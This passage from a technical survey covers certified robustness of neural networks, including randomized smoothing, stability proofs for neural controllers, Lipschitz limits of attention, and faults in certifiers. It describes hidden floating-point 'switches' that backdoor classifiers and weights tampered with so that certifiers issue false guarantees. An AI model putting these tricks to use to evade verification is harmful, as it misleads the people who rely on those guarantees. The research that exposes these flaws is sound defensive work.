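The same conflict appears on real images. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues obtained their best certified accuracy at radius 0.5 with σ = 0.25, and the smoothed classifier labelled 67% of unaltered images correctly. For radius 3 they needed σ = 1, which lowered that figure to 44%. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a change of length 1 could move one colour value from 0 to 1, or 1,000 values by about 8/255 each.

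In one experiment, certifying an ImageNet image took 110 seconds, whereas a prediction from 100 samples took 0.15 seconds. Certifying all 50,000 test images takes over 1,500 GPU-hours, according to *RRISE* (2026). Brau and colleagues regard this computing time and the merely probabilistic guarantee as the two main drawbacks of smoothing.

### Removing the noise before classification

An ordinary classifier performs badly on heavily noisy images because it was not trained on any, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. Another solution is to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and the classifier together form a base classifier.

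Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, combined a ready-made classifier with a *diffusion model*, an image generator that learns to remove noise. They certified 71% of ImageNet images at a Euclidean radius of 0.5, 14 percentage points above the previous record, without retraining either model. The pipeline processes each noisy copy in three steps:

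1. Find the diffusion model's time step whose noise level matches σ, and rescale the noisy image to suit it.
2. Have the model predict the noise, and subtract the prediction in a single pass.
3. Classify the result and count it as one vote.

The diffusion model never predicts the added noise perfectly. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, show that the cleaned image equals the original plus σ times the error in the predicted noise. The classifier therefore receives images that differ from those it was trained on, especially at high noise levels. To address this, they use a method similar to adversarial training. For each training image, they adjust the random noise by gradient steps until the classifier's loss on the cleaned image is large, and then train the classifier on that cleaned image.

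The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet. The middle row shows the version of the 2022 pipeline that Hedayatnia and colleagues used for comparison, with a classifier trained on ordinary denoised images. The clean accuracies vary because the best noise level depends on the radius.

| Method | Clean | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy images (Cohen and colleagues) | 44–67% | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
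| Diffusion model, ordinary fine-tuning | 67–76% | 68% | 59% | 39% | 22% |
| Diffusion model, worst-case noise (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 68–79% | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues used only 100 test images, so the 74% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. They also took 10,000 samples per image instead of 100,000, which matters at large radii. To certify a radius of 3 with σ = 1, at most three of 10,000 votes may go to other classes, compared with about 100 of 100,000. The smaller sample may therefore explain some of the accuracy lost at this radius.

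These results are much higher than those of deterministic certificates from norm-1 layers. LipNeXt certified 22.4% of ImageNet images at radius 1, though it needs only one run per image and its guarantee is not probabilistic. *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks* (Delattre and Cao, 2025) states that smoothing can certify radii of up to about 3.

Cleaning an image in many small steps can restore more detail, but it does not always improve the certificate. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports that the extra steps add randomness, which makes the votes less consistent. Cleaning each noisy copy five times and taking a majority raised certified accuracy but lowered accuracy on unaltered images. The repeated cleaning also multiplies the running time. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, measured up to 52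 minutes per ImageNet image for one pipeline with many steps and repeated votes.

Lei and colleagues replace the denoiser and classifier with a single network. In pre-training, the network learns to represent the same image similarly at neighbouring noise levels, and different images differently. Fine-tuning then trains it to predict class labels. The resulting network classifies a noisy image in one pass, without first producing a clean one. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy was on average 5.3% higher than that of the 2022 diffusion pipeline, and up to 11.6% higher at large radii, with about one eighty-fifth of the computation.

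### Replacing the samples

The recent paper *RRISE* proposes avoiding most of the sampling by training a second model to estimate the radius, so that a new image no longer needs thousands of runs. The estimate is a certificate only if the second model's error is also bounded.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates how noise spreads through a linear approximation of the network and fits a probability distribution to the result. It reports certification almost ten times faster than ordinary smoothing. On CIFAR-10, for changes measured in the 1-norm, it reports a certified accuracy of 86.1% at radius 0.5 and 81.0% at radius 3. The best earlier method in its table reaches 69.8% and 29.2%.

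These figures may be unreliable, because Cohen and colleagues' theorem requires a valid bound on the network's real vote, and a linear approximation can give a badly wrong estimate of that vote. At x = 0, software computes a gradient of 0 for the worked network, so the linear approximation equals −1 everywhere. Under this approximation, noise would never change the answer, and the radius would appear to be infinite.

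Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, compute a radius with a formula instead of adding noise. They pass the image through a pretrained encoder, model each class in the encoder's output as a normal distribution, and compute the radius in that output space. Converting it into a radius for the image requires an upper bound on the encoder's local Lipschitz constant. They report competitive certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

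### Limits in high dimensions

Gaussian noise suits Euclidean perturbations. A change of at most r in each of d entries can have a Euclidean length of up to r√d, so a Euclidean radius R certifies an ∞-norm radius of R/√d. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a Euclidean radius of 1 covers changes of only 0.66/255 per colour value, less than one brightness step. Certifying changes of 8/255 would take a Euclidean radius of 12.2. With 100,000 samples, that would require a noise level σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

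Choosing another kind of noise does not solve the problem. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) explains this with a classifier that depends only on the sum of the input's d entries. Raising every entry by r raises the sum by dr. Independent noise with standard deviation σ in each entry partly cancels out, so the sum varies by only about σ√d. A change of about σ/√d per entry is therefore enough to shift the vote.

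For any symmetric, continuous noise that is independent and identically distributed across entries, they prove that the largest certifiable ∞-norm radius is at most

(σ / (2√2 · √d)) · (1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B), if p_A is at least ½.

With σ = 1, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, this limit is 4.6/255 for the 224-by-224 image, while Gaussian noise certifies 1.5/255. Uniform noise does worse, with a limit that shrinks in proportion to 1/d.

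Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming independent noise. To guarantee a fixed ∞-norm radius for every base classifier, a noise distribution must have a variance that grows at least in proportion to d in 99% of its entries. Dividing the Gaussian radius by √d therefore gives almost the best ∞-norm radius that smoothing can guarantee in general.

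Blum and colleagues' theorem applies to methods that work for every base classifier, so a certificate could avoid its limit by using more information about the particular network. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) describes double sampling, which also measures the vote under a second, truncated noise distribution. Double sampling can certify Euclidean radii that grow in proportion to √d, which would offset the division by √d. The theorem implies that it cannot do this for every network.

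It is less clear whether high dimensions also weaken Euclidean certificates. The radius formula does not include the number of entries, and Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images remain recognisable under more noise, which allows a larger σ. However, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, derive an upper limit on the Euclidean radius that falls in proportion to 1/√d. They split each image into two smaller ones and smooth them separately. This raises the limit, but the limit still falls in proportion to 1/√d when the two smaller images are the same size.

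## Feedback loops, sequence models and transformers

All the certificates so far concern a single run of a network. A network that controls a drone runs many times a second, and each command changes the measurements it receives next. A small error can therefore return to the input and grow.

### Gain over time

In a feedback loop, the inputs and outputs are signals, which are lists of values over time. The size of a signal is the square root of the sum of its squared values. The *gain* of a system that starts at rest is the largest ratio of output size to input size.

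A system with state x and input u that follows x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + u_t has a gain of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. A single input of 1 produces states of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and repeating that input at every step eventually brings the state close to 2. A system that keeps a fraction α of its state at each step has a gain of 1/(1 − α), which grows without limit as α approaches 1. A network without memory that outputs 0 for an input of 0 has a gain no larger than its Lipschitz constant.

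The *small-gain theorem*, which George Zames published in 1966, states that a loop is stable if the product of the gains around it is below 1. Suppose a controller with gain γ₂ steers a system with gain γ₁, and a disturbance d enters the system along with the controller's commands. The system's output y then satisfies

‖y‖ ≤ γ₁(‖d‖ + γ₂‖y‖), and so ‖y‖ ≤ γ₁‖d‖ / (1 − γ₁γ₂) if γ₁γ₂ < 1.

The full proof applies this to a finite stretch of time first, so that ‖y‖ is certain to be finite.

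A controller can have a modest Lipschitz constant and still make the loop unstable. The worked network without its final subtraction of 1 computes |x|, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. If it controls the system above, a positive state follows x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + x_t = 1.5x_t, so a disturbance of 0.001 exceeds 1 after 18 steps and keeps growing. The product of the gains is 2 · 1 = 2, so the theorem doesn't guarantee stability. Scaling the network down to 0.4|x| lowers the product to 0.8. The theorem then limits the total amplification of disturbances to 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10, which is the exact value for this loop.

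The theorem does not account for the direction of the controller's output. A network that computes −x also has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it gives x_{t+1} = −0.5x_t, which is stable. The theorem also cannot prove stability when the controlled system is unstable on its own, such as a pendulum balanced upright, because that system's gain is infinite.

### Lyapunov functions

A *Lyapunov function* V can prove stability in such cases. Like an energy, V is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives these conditions for a region around the target.

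The system x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t + u_t is unstable without control. A small ReLU network, ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x + 1) + 1, computes a controller that outputs −x, clipped to between −1 and 1. For states between −4 and 4, this output equals −s·x with s between 0.25 and 1. Each step therefore multiplies the state by 1.2 − s, which is between 0.2 and 0.95, so V(x) = x² falls and the state converges to 0. Without the limit on x, s could be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the factor could be as large as 1.2 and the proof would fail. The true *region of attraction*, the set of starting states that lead to the target, contains all states strictly between −5 and 5. At −5 and 5 the controller only holds the state in place, and outside this range the state grows without bound.

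Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, automate this argument, using quadratic constraints like those of LipSDP:

1. Assume a range for the inputs of the first layer's units, and use interval propagation to find ranges for all later units.
2. For each unit, use the range to narrow the slope limits of 0 and 1 in its quadratic constraint. The slopes here are those of straight lines from the unit's value at the target to its other values in the range. For a hyperbolic tangent unit with a target input of 0 and a range from −2 to 2, the limits become 0.48 and 1.
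3. Use a semidefinite program to find a matrix P for which V(x) = (x − x*)ᵀP(x − x*) falls at every step that the constraints allow, where x* is the target.
4. In the same program, require the ellipsoid V ≤ 1 to lie within the range assumed at the start.

Because V only decreases, a state that starts in the ellipsoid stays there, and the assumed ranges remain valid. The basic theorem covers linear systems, and an extension allows for delays and imperfectly known dynamics.

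*Stability of Non-linear Neural Feedback Loops using Sum of Squares* (2022) reports a stability proof for an inverted pendulum, half a metre long and weighing 150 grams, with a motor controlled by a neural network. The Lyapunov function is valid for angles within 0.3 radians (17 degrees) of upright and angular velocities within 1.4 radians per second. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) verifies the Lyapunov condition for another pendulum over a much larger region, the full circle of angles and velocities up to 5. This proof applies to a neural network trained to imitate the pendulum's motion, but the controller also brought the pendulum upright in simulations with the original equations.

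For each box, the guaranteed region of attraction is a set of the form V < c that fits entirely inside the box, not the whole box. A pendulum that starts near the edge could swing out of the box, where V may rise.

General-purpose verifiers can check Lyapunov conditions too. Li and colleagues combine the controller, the dynamics and the Lyapunov function V into one function and use alpha-beta-CROWN to bound it over a box of states. V cannot fall further at the target, so they allow a small tolerance. In one example, the condition is V(next state) < 0.9·V(x) + 10⁻⁶. This guarantees that V falls to about 10⁻⁵, but not that it reaches zero, as long as the state stays in the box.

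Ladner and colleagues describe problems of this type from the 2026 verification competition. The problems concern the controller of a simulated quadrotor that moves in two dimensions, with a ReLU network replacing the equations of motion. Each problem covers a randomly chosen ring of states, c₁ < V(x) < c₂.

### Sequence models with a built-in gain limit

A *recurrent* network contains a feedback loop of its own, because it carries an internal state from one input to the next. In a *state-space model*, each layer updates this state linearly and applies an activation function only to its output:

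x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t, y_t = ρ(Cx_t + Du_t).

A designer could limit the gain of each layer and multiply the limits, but the product is often far too large, as it is for ordinary networks. Yoshino, Uchida and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSM*, avoid the product by passing information between layers. They compare two runs of the network on different inputs and require, at every step,

stored difference after + output difference ≤ stored difference before + input difference.

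Each term is a squared difference between the two runs, weighted by a matrix. The stored differences start at zero and cancel when all the steps are added up, so the total output difference cannot exceed the total input difference. Each layer uses the previous layer's output weights as its own input weights, so the limit applies to the whole network. A generalised Cayley transform produces matrices A, B, C and D that satisfy the inequality for any values of the trainable parameters.

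Yoshino and colleagues searched for inputs and parameters that would push the gain above a limit of 1. They ran 100 searches for each of 16 combinations of depth and state size, and the largest gain they found was always between 0.997 and 1. Some networks in the family therefore come very close to the limit, although a trained one may not.

They then trained two-layer networks to imitate the system x_t = 0.9x_{t−1} + u_t, y_t = tanh(x_t), whose gain can reach 10. With the limit set to 10, LipSSM had a normalised squared error of 0.0031, compared with 0.43 for the best version of LipKernel, an earlier convolutional design with the same type of guarantee. LipKernel uses only a fixed number of recent inputs, at most 21 in this test. This cannot fully explain the difference in error, since LipSSM was also far more accurate when the system kept only a tenth of its state at each step. LipSSM took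 about ten times as long to train and to run. The test was also tiny, as LipSSM had only 50 parameters.

### Why attention has no global Lipschitz constant

The *transformer*, the standard design for language models, splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a vector. Its *attention* layers replace each token's vector with a weighted average of all the vectors in the sequence. The weights depend on dot products between the vectors, so they change with the input, whereas an ordinary layer's weights stay fixed after training.

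With one number per token, the output at position i is

f_i = Σ_j P_ij x_j, where P_ij = exp(x_i x_j) / Σ_k exp(x_i x_k).

In the sequence (0, s, −s), the first token is 0, so all its dot products are 0 and the three weights are equal. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih show in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) that when the first token is 0, the derivative of f₁ with respect to x₁ is the variance of the sequence plus the token's weight on itself. Here this is 2s²/3 + 1/3, which is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. With s = 100, raising the first token from 0 to 0.1 moves almost all the weight to the second token, and the output rises from 0 to nearly 100. The derivative grows without limit as s increases, so no finite Lipschitz constant covers every input.

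The growth comes from multiplying inputs by each other, not from *softmax*, the formula that turns dot products into weights. Luo and colleagues show that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of only ½.

### Limiting attention

Kim and colleagues replace the dot product with the negative squared distance between two tokens. For the sequence (0, 10, −10), almost all of the first token's weight then falls on itself, and the derivative is about 1. The full layer has a finite Lipschitz constant only if two of its weight matrices are equal. Kim and colleagues' bound on this constant still grows with sequence length N, in proportion to log N under the ∞-norm and √N · log N under the Euclidean norm.

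The reduction in accuracy depends on depth. Kim and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next character. With two layers, the test loss was 1.061 for standard attention, 1.168 for distance-based attention, and 1.246 for distance-based attention with each attention layer scaled down to a Lipschitz constant below 1. At the best depth for each type, the losses were 1.017, 1.008 and 1.029 respectively. Standard attention failed to train beyond 10 layers at a fixed learning rate, while the other two trained with up to 18.

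Another remedy keeps dot products but limits the inputs. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that if each of n token vectors has a length of at most R, the Lipschitz constant of an attention layer is at most

√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n),

where A and V are matrices made from the layer's weights. With ‖A‖ = ‖V‖ = R = 1, the bound is 39 for 100 tokens and 387 for 10,000. On real text of up to 100 tokens, Castin and colleagues found that the local constant in the language model BERT grew only about as fast as the fourth root of the length. Inputs that they designed to be sensitive reached the square-root rate of the bound.

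Most transformers already limit R by normalising each vector before it reaches the attention layer. But the usual normalisation divides by the spread of the vector's entries, so it greatly amplifies changes to a vector whose entries are nearly equal.

The distribution of attention also matters. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) gives a local bound that depends on the spectral norm of the matrix of attention weights. This norm is 1 when every token attends equally to all N tokens and √N when they all attend only to the same one, a tenfold difference for 100 tokens.

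Researchers disagree about how much the missing global constant matters. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that its absence is not a significant limitation in practice, because a real model has finitely many possible inputs. Kim and colleagues had already argued that a finite constant can still be too large to be useful.

Experiments with whole transformers support Kim and colleagues. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) removed the normalisation steps, divided the dot products by a larger number than usual and limited the norm of every weight matrix throughout training. On internet text, a model with 145 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound of 10 predicted the next token correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an unrestricted model. With a bound of 10¹¹⁰, accuracy was 36.5%. Matching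 the unrestricted model's accuracy required a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training text.

With a bound of 10²⁶⁴, a margin of 10 would certify a radius of roughly 10⁻²⁶³. The model's true sensitivity is probably far below this bound. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unrestricted model. Small models do better, and one with about two million parameters and a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's text.

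In their October 2026 tutorial, Brau and colleagues write that they know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They consider Lipschitz limits in transformers more useful for stabilizing training than for certification. Verifiers that bound a trained model's output around one input have had some success with small vision transformers of fewer than 100,000 parameters.

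### Small changes to text

A bound on changes to token vectors does not directly give a guarantee about text. Text changes in discrete steps, and replacing one token with another may move its vector a long way. Inserting a single letter also shifts everything after it, so a position-by-position comparison would show a large change.

*Edit distance*, also called Levenshtein distance, avoids this problem. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, certify convolutional text classifiers under this distance. Their method, LipsLev, works as follows:

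1. Extend edit distance to sequences of vectors. Inserting or deleting a vector costs its length, and replacing one vector with another costs the distance between them.
2. Bound the Lipschitz constant of each layer under this distance. A convolution treats a passage the same way wherever it appears, so text that has merely shifted adds no cost.
3. Multiply the layer constants to get a bound G on how much one edit can change the lead over a rival class.
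4. Divide the lead by G and round down. A lead of 2.5 with G = 1 certifies two edits.

During training, they divide each layer's output by its constant, so that G is at most 1. For each classifier, the table shows results for the version with the highest certified accuracy at one edit. Attacked accuracy is measured under the Charmer attack.

| Texts | Clean | Certified, 1 edit | Attacked, 1 edit | Certified, 2 edits | Attacked, 2 edits |
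|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG-News) | 74.8% | 38.8% | 62.2% | 13.9% | 46.5% |
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | 69.7% | 18.7% | 45.3% | 1.8% | 26.1% |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 74.6% | 31.4% | 67.4% | 5.9% | 59.8% |
| Fake news (50 articles) | 98.0% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 75.3% | 79.3% |

For one edit, a computer can try every possible change, up to 85,686 per text. On the news topics, this showed that the true robust accuracy was 62.1%, so the certificate missed more than a third of the robust texts. But this check took 29 seconds per text, compared with about 0.01 seconds for LipsLev, and becomes impractical at two edits. The limit also lowers accuracy. Without it, similar classifiers labelled up to 89% of short film reviews correctly, but none of their answers could be certified.

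A certificate for a few character edits does not cover rephrasing. Changing "film" to "movie" takes five edits and preserves the meaning, while changing "good" to "bad" takes three and reverses it. If that word decides whether a review is positive, a correct classifier has to change its answer within three edits, so a better method could not certify a larger radius. Other certificates, including some for transformers, allow each word to change to any synonym on a fixed list, but they cover only those substitutions. Versions of randomized smoothing can also handle inserted, deleted and reordered words, with a probabilistic guarantee.

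### Large language models

LipsLev does not extend directly to large language models. Its classifiers had one convolutional layer and processed text character by character. Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that a language model's tokenizer groups characters before they reach the network, so a certificate would also need a bound on how many tokens one edit can change. Character-level transformers would avoid this problem, but they tend to perform poorly. Standard attention also has no global Lipschitz constant.

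A model that writes text also forms a feedback loop, since each token it produces becomes part of its next input. Suppose it always picks the highest-scoring token. To prove that a small change to the prompt leaves a 100-token answer intact, we must prove that all 100 choices stay the same. If a single choice changes, the rest of the answer may differ completely.

Existing proofs cover much smaller models or much simpler tasks. The sentence classifiers in the 2026 verification competition had about 4,000 parameters. Newhouse and colleagues' model with a bound of 10 had 145 million, but the bound applies to its token vectors, and the model's accuracy was poor. By 2025, companies were training language models with a trillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many as that model. Randomized smoothing could in principle certify a model of that size when it chooses from a fixed list of labels, but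 the certificate would cover only the majority vote over many altered copies of the text.

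## Rounding errors and faulty certifiers

Almost every certificate described so far relies on a theorem about real numbers, but computers round the numbers they store. Many networks run in float32, a 32-bit floating-point format that keeps 24 binary digits of each number, or about seven decimal digits. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) give the sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ as an example in *No Soundness in the Real World*. A float32 program that works from left to right returns 0, because the format cannot store 2²⁴ + 1. A 64-bit program returns 1, and so does a float32 program that subtracts 2²⁴ before adding 1.

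Rounding errors can make a certificate false, whether they occur when the network computes its scores or when the certifier computes the radius. Programming mistakes can also make a certificate false.

### Faults in the GloRo code

An underestimated Lipschitz constant makes the certified radius too large. If a program calculated the constant of the network in the worked example as 0.5 instead of 1, it would certify a radius of 2 at x = 0, twice the true radius.

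In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three faults of this general kind in the published code for GloRo, the training method that adds an "abstain" class.

The first fault is in how the code computes spectral norms. It uses power iteration, and it adds 10⁻⁹ to the vector's length to avoid dividing by zero when it rescales the vector. This makes no practical difference unless the layer's weights are tiny, in which case the vector keeps shrinking and the estimate comes out too low. For a layer with a single weight of 0.00001, the code returned about 0.0000094, 6% below the true norm.

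The error can be far larger. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary digit classifier, without trying to make it robust, and then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last. The two changes cancel, so the true Lipschitz constant barely changed, but the certification code's estimate of it became very small. The code then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a Euclidean radius of 1.58. Attacks within that radius changed the prediction for 8,682 of the test images it had certified.

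The second fault is in how the code compares scores. To find the runner-up, it should exclude only the winning class, but it excludes every class with the top score. If all the scores are equal, no runner-up remains and the code certifies the input at any radius, even though the input lies exactly on a decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can find such an input by gradient descent, as Tobler and colleagues did for three image classifiers.

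The third fault comes from rounding. For a toy network with weights of about 10⁻³⁸, the code computed a Lipschitz constant of 0 and certified every input at every radius.

### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Dafny accepts the program only if it can prove that the code meets its specification. Here the specification states that if the program certifies an output at radius ε, no input within ε of the original one changes the predicted class. Three choices made the proof possible:

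- The program calculates with exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers.
- It bounds each spectral norm by Gram iteration, which stays above the true value. To keep the fractions short, it cuts them to 16 decimal places in every round, and adds a bound on the resulting error.
- It rounds every square root up.

On networks that nobody had tampered with, the new verified program and the old GloRo code gave nearly the same results. Their certified accuracies were 95.40% and 95.41% for a digit classifier at radius 0.3, and 35.95% and 36.17% for a CIFAR-10 classifier at radius 0.141. The faults therefore seem to matter mainly for unusual or deliberately altered weights, such as those of a downloaded model whose publisher wants it to look robust.

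Computing the Lipschitz bounds with exact fractions is slow, taking 17 minutes for the digit classifier and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 classifier. This is done only once per network, and certifying an output then takes about 8 milliseconds. The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases. Its specification also assumes that the network calculates with exact real numbers, so the proof does not cover rounding errors in the network itself.

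### Counterexamples caused by rounding

A network computed with rounding has no useful Lipschitz constant, because its output changes in steps. In float32, the numbers just below 1 are 2⁻²⁴ apart. The worked network's computed score is −1 at x = 2⁻²⁵, but at the next float32 number, only 2⁻⁴⁸ higher, it is −1 + 2⁻²⁴. The output changes 2²⁴ (almost 17 million) times as much as the input, although the exact score has a slope of 1. The step would be the same size even if the two inputs were closer together.

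Global Lipschitz bounds usually overestimate a network's sensitivity, which might offset rounding errors. Murray (2026) tested this in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, using the same verified certifier and three image classifiers as Tobler and colleagues.

Murray first searched for any false certificate, starting from a test image, using an attack to cross the decision boundary, and then repeatedly halving the distance back. Murray stopped after finding 30 counterexamples for each network. In each one, the certifier had certified an input at some radius, but the float32 network gave a different answer within that radius. The radii were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. Coarser formats gave larger radii. They were between about 0.0004 and 0.009 in 16-bit arithmetic and at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ in 64-bit arithmetic.

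The second search was closer to ordinary use. For each test image certified at the network's standard radius, it used projected gradient descent to look for another valid 8-bit image within that radius that the network classified differently, and it found none. To produce a false certificate, the rounding errors would have to exceed both the margin by which the image passed the check and the conservatism of the Lipschitz bound. The errors were tiny in these networks, but the certifier does not check their size.

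Someone who controls the weights can make them large enough for rounding errors to invalidate a certificate. Suppose a program adds 40 million to |x| in the worked network, then subtracts it before subtracting the final 1. In real arithmetic this changes nothing, so at x = 3 the score is still 2 and the certified radius is still 2. But float32 numbers near 40 million are 4 apart. At x = 1.9 the sum rounds to 40,000,000, so the computed score is −1 and the answer is "no", even though x = 1.9 is only 1.1 from x = 3 and therefore inside the certified radius.

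Murray did much the same to the digit classifier, adding a million to every unit in its last hidden layer and cancelling the addition in the output layer. This made the rounding errors about a million times larger, while accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The verified certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of them, the search found another image within the radius that the network classified differently. After similar changes to two other networks, the search refuted 204 certificates for a classifier of clothing pictures (2.5% of those issued) and 370 for the CIFAR-10 classifier (7.9%), at those networks' standard radii. More of the certificates may be false, because the search can miss counterexamples.

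### Adding rounding to the margin check

Murray's repair keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and bounds the rounding errors separately. Let m be the computed lead over a rival class at the input x, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of that lead. The usual check is m > Lε. The repaired check is

m − Lε − E_centre − E_ball > 0.

It follows the lead from x to any other input x′ in the ball:

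1. The exact lead at x may be lower than the computed one, by at most E_centre.
2. Between x and x′, the exact lead falls by at most Lε.
3. The computed lead at x′ may be lower than the exact one, by at most E_ball.

If the lead is 1.25, L is 4 and ε is 0.3, the usual check passes by 0.05. It still passes after subtracting rounding bounds of 0.01 and 0.02, but fails with two bounds of 0.03. In the worked network with the added 40 million, the computed score at x = 3 is 3 and each rounding error can be as large as 2. The check becomes 3 − ε − 2 − 2 > 0, which fails at every radius.

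The two error bounds come from a layer-by-layer calculation. If D is the largest possible rounding error in a layer's input, the error in its output is at most αD + β. The factor α is close to the layer's spectral norm. The term β covers new rounding errors and grows with the size of the numbers that the layer handles, so huge biases make it large. When a float32 unit adds up 784 products, in any order, the new error is at most about 0.005% of the sum of their absolute values, plus a tiny allowance for numbers close to zero. The certifier also checks that no input in the ball can produce a number too large for the format.

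The repaired certifier rejected every certificate that Murray's searches had refuted, and it certified nothing on the altered networks at their standard radii. The table shows how the repair affects certification of unaltered networks. "Exact" is the certified accuracy when the certifier ignores rounding in the network.

| Task | Radius | Exact | With rounding bounds | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
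| Digits (MNIST) | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| Small colour images (CIFAR-10) | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| Particle physics data (HIGGS) | 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| Characters, 62 classes (EMNIST) | 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| Characters, 47 classes (EMNIST) | 0.3 | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment and measured how much the float32 values differed. These measurements replace some of the worst-case assumptions with bounds that are smaller but still valid.

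CIFAR-10 loses the most because its inputs are long relative to the certified radius. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input, while the Lipschitz allowance grows with the radius. CIFAR-10 inputs are about 207 times as long as the radius, compared with 35 times for the 62-class character data. The network's size does not explain the difference, since the character network has the same hidden layers and loses less than one percentage point.

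Accounting for rounding can reduce the certified accuracy of other methods much more. Murray compared the repair with a modified version of GPUPoly, a verifier that propagates linear bounds and allows for rounding at every multiplication. On the clothing images, GPUPoly's certified accuracy fell from 49.43% to 17.49% once it allowed for float32 rounding, even though the modified version underestimated the rounding error. GPUPoly certified ∞-norm balls that fit inside Murray's Euclidean balls, so the drop is more informative than the absolute figures. Neither tool certified any inputs in 16-bit arithmetic.

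The repair also computes its spectral norms faster, taking 19.5 seconds for the CIFAR-10 network instead of many hours. Murray runs Gram iteration in 64-bit floating point and adds a proven bound on the rounding error.

### The same network on different machines

Murray's bound covers any order of addition, but only in the number format that the certifier assumes. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depends on details such as the order of addition and the number format. One contains a unit that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, and the result switches a hidden mechanism that changes the predictions. One digit classifier was right on 98.11% of test images in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic, while another was accurate in 32-bit arithmetic but not in 64-bit.

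Other switches respond to the order in which numbers are added, which can vary with the hardware, the software and the number of images processed together. In PyTorch on a graphics processor, one network classified 0.11% of images correctly when it processed them one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten. *TAO* (2025) also lists merged operations and scheduling changes as reasons results vary between runs.

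Szász and colleagues tried ten verifier configurations on 100 images. All ten missed the precision switch when they ran in a different precision from the one that triggered it. All ten also missed the hardest order switch. That switch never went off in any of the eight environments tested, so this failure shows a gap in the proofs rather than an observed fault. The switches are deliberate backdoors, and Murray's results suggest that ordinary networks are much less affected. Szász and colleagues expect that a verifier will have to know the deployed program's precision, rounding rules and order of operations to give a guarantee for it. If a program always adds in the same order, interval bounds that follow that order and its rounding are sound for it.

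### Borderline answers in the competition

The organisers of the annual verification competition face the same problem when two tools disagree. In earlier years they accepted a counterexample that met the problem's conditions within a small tolerance, so two opposite answers could both be correct. Suppose the winning class's smallest lead anywhere in a ball is 0.00005. One tool could prove that the prediction never changes in the ball, while another could submit the input with that smallest lead, which counted as a failure within a tolerance of 0.0001.

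Ladner and colleagues describe the stricter rule for 2026. The submitted input must lie inside the permitted region, with no tolerance. The organisers then run the network on it with a fixed version of the same software. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and any tool that reported a proof loses points. If the output violates it only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the input still earns full points, but the counterexample does not count against tools that reported a proof.

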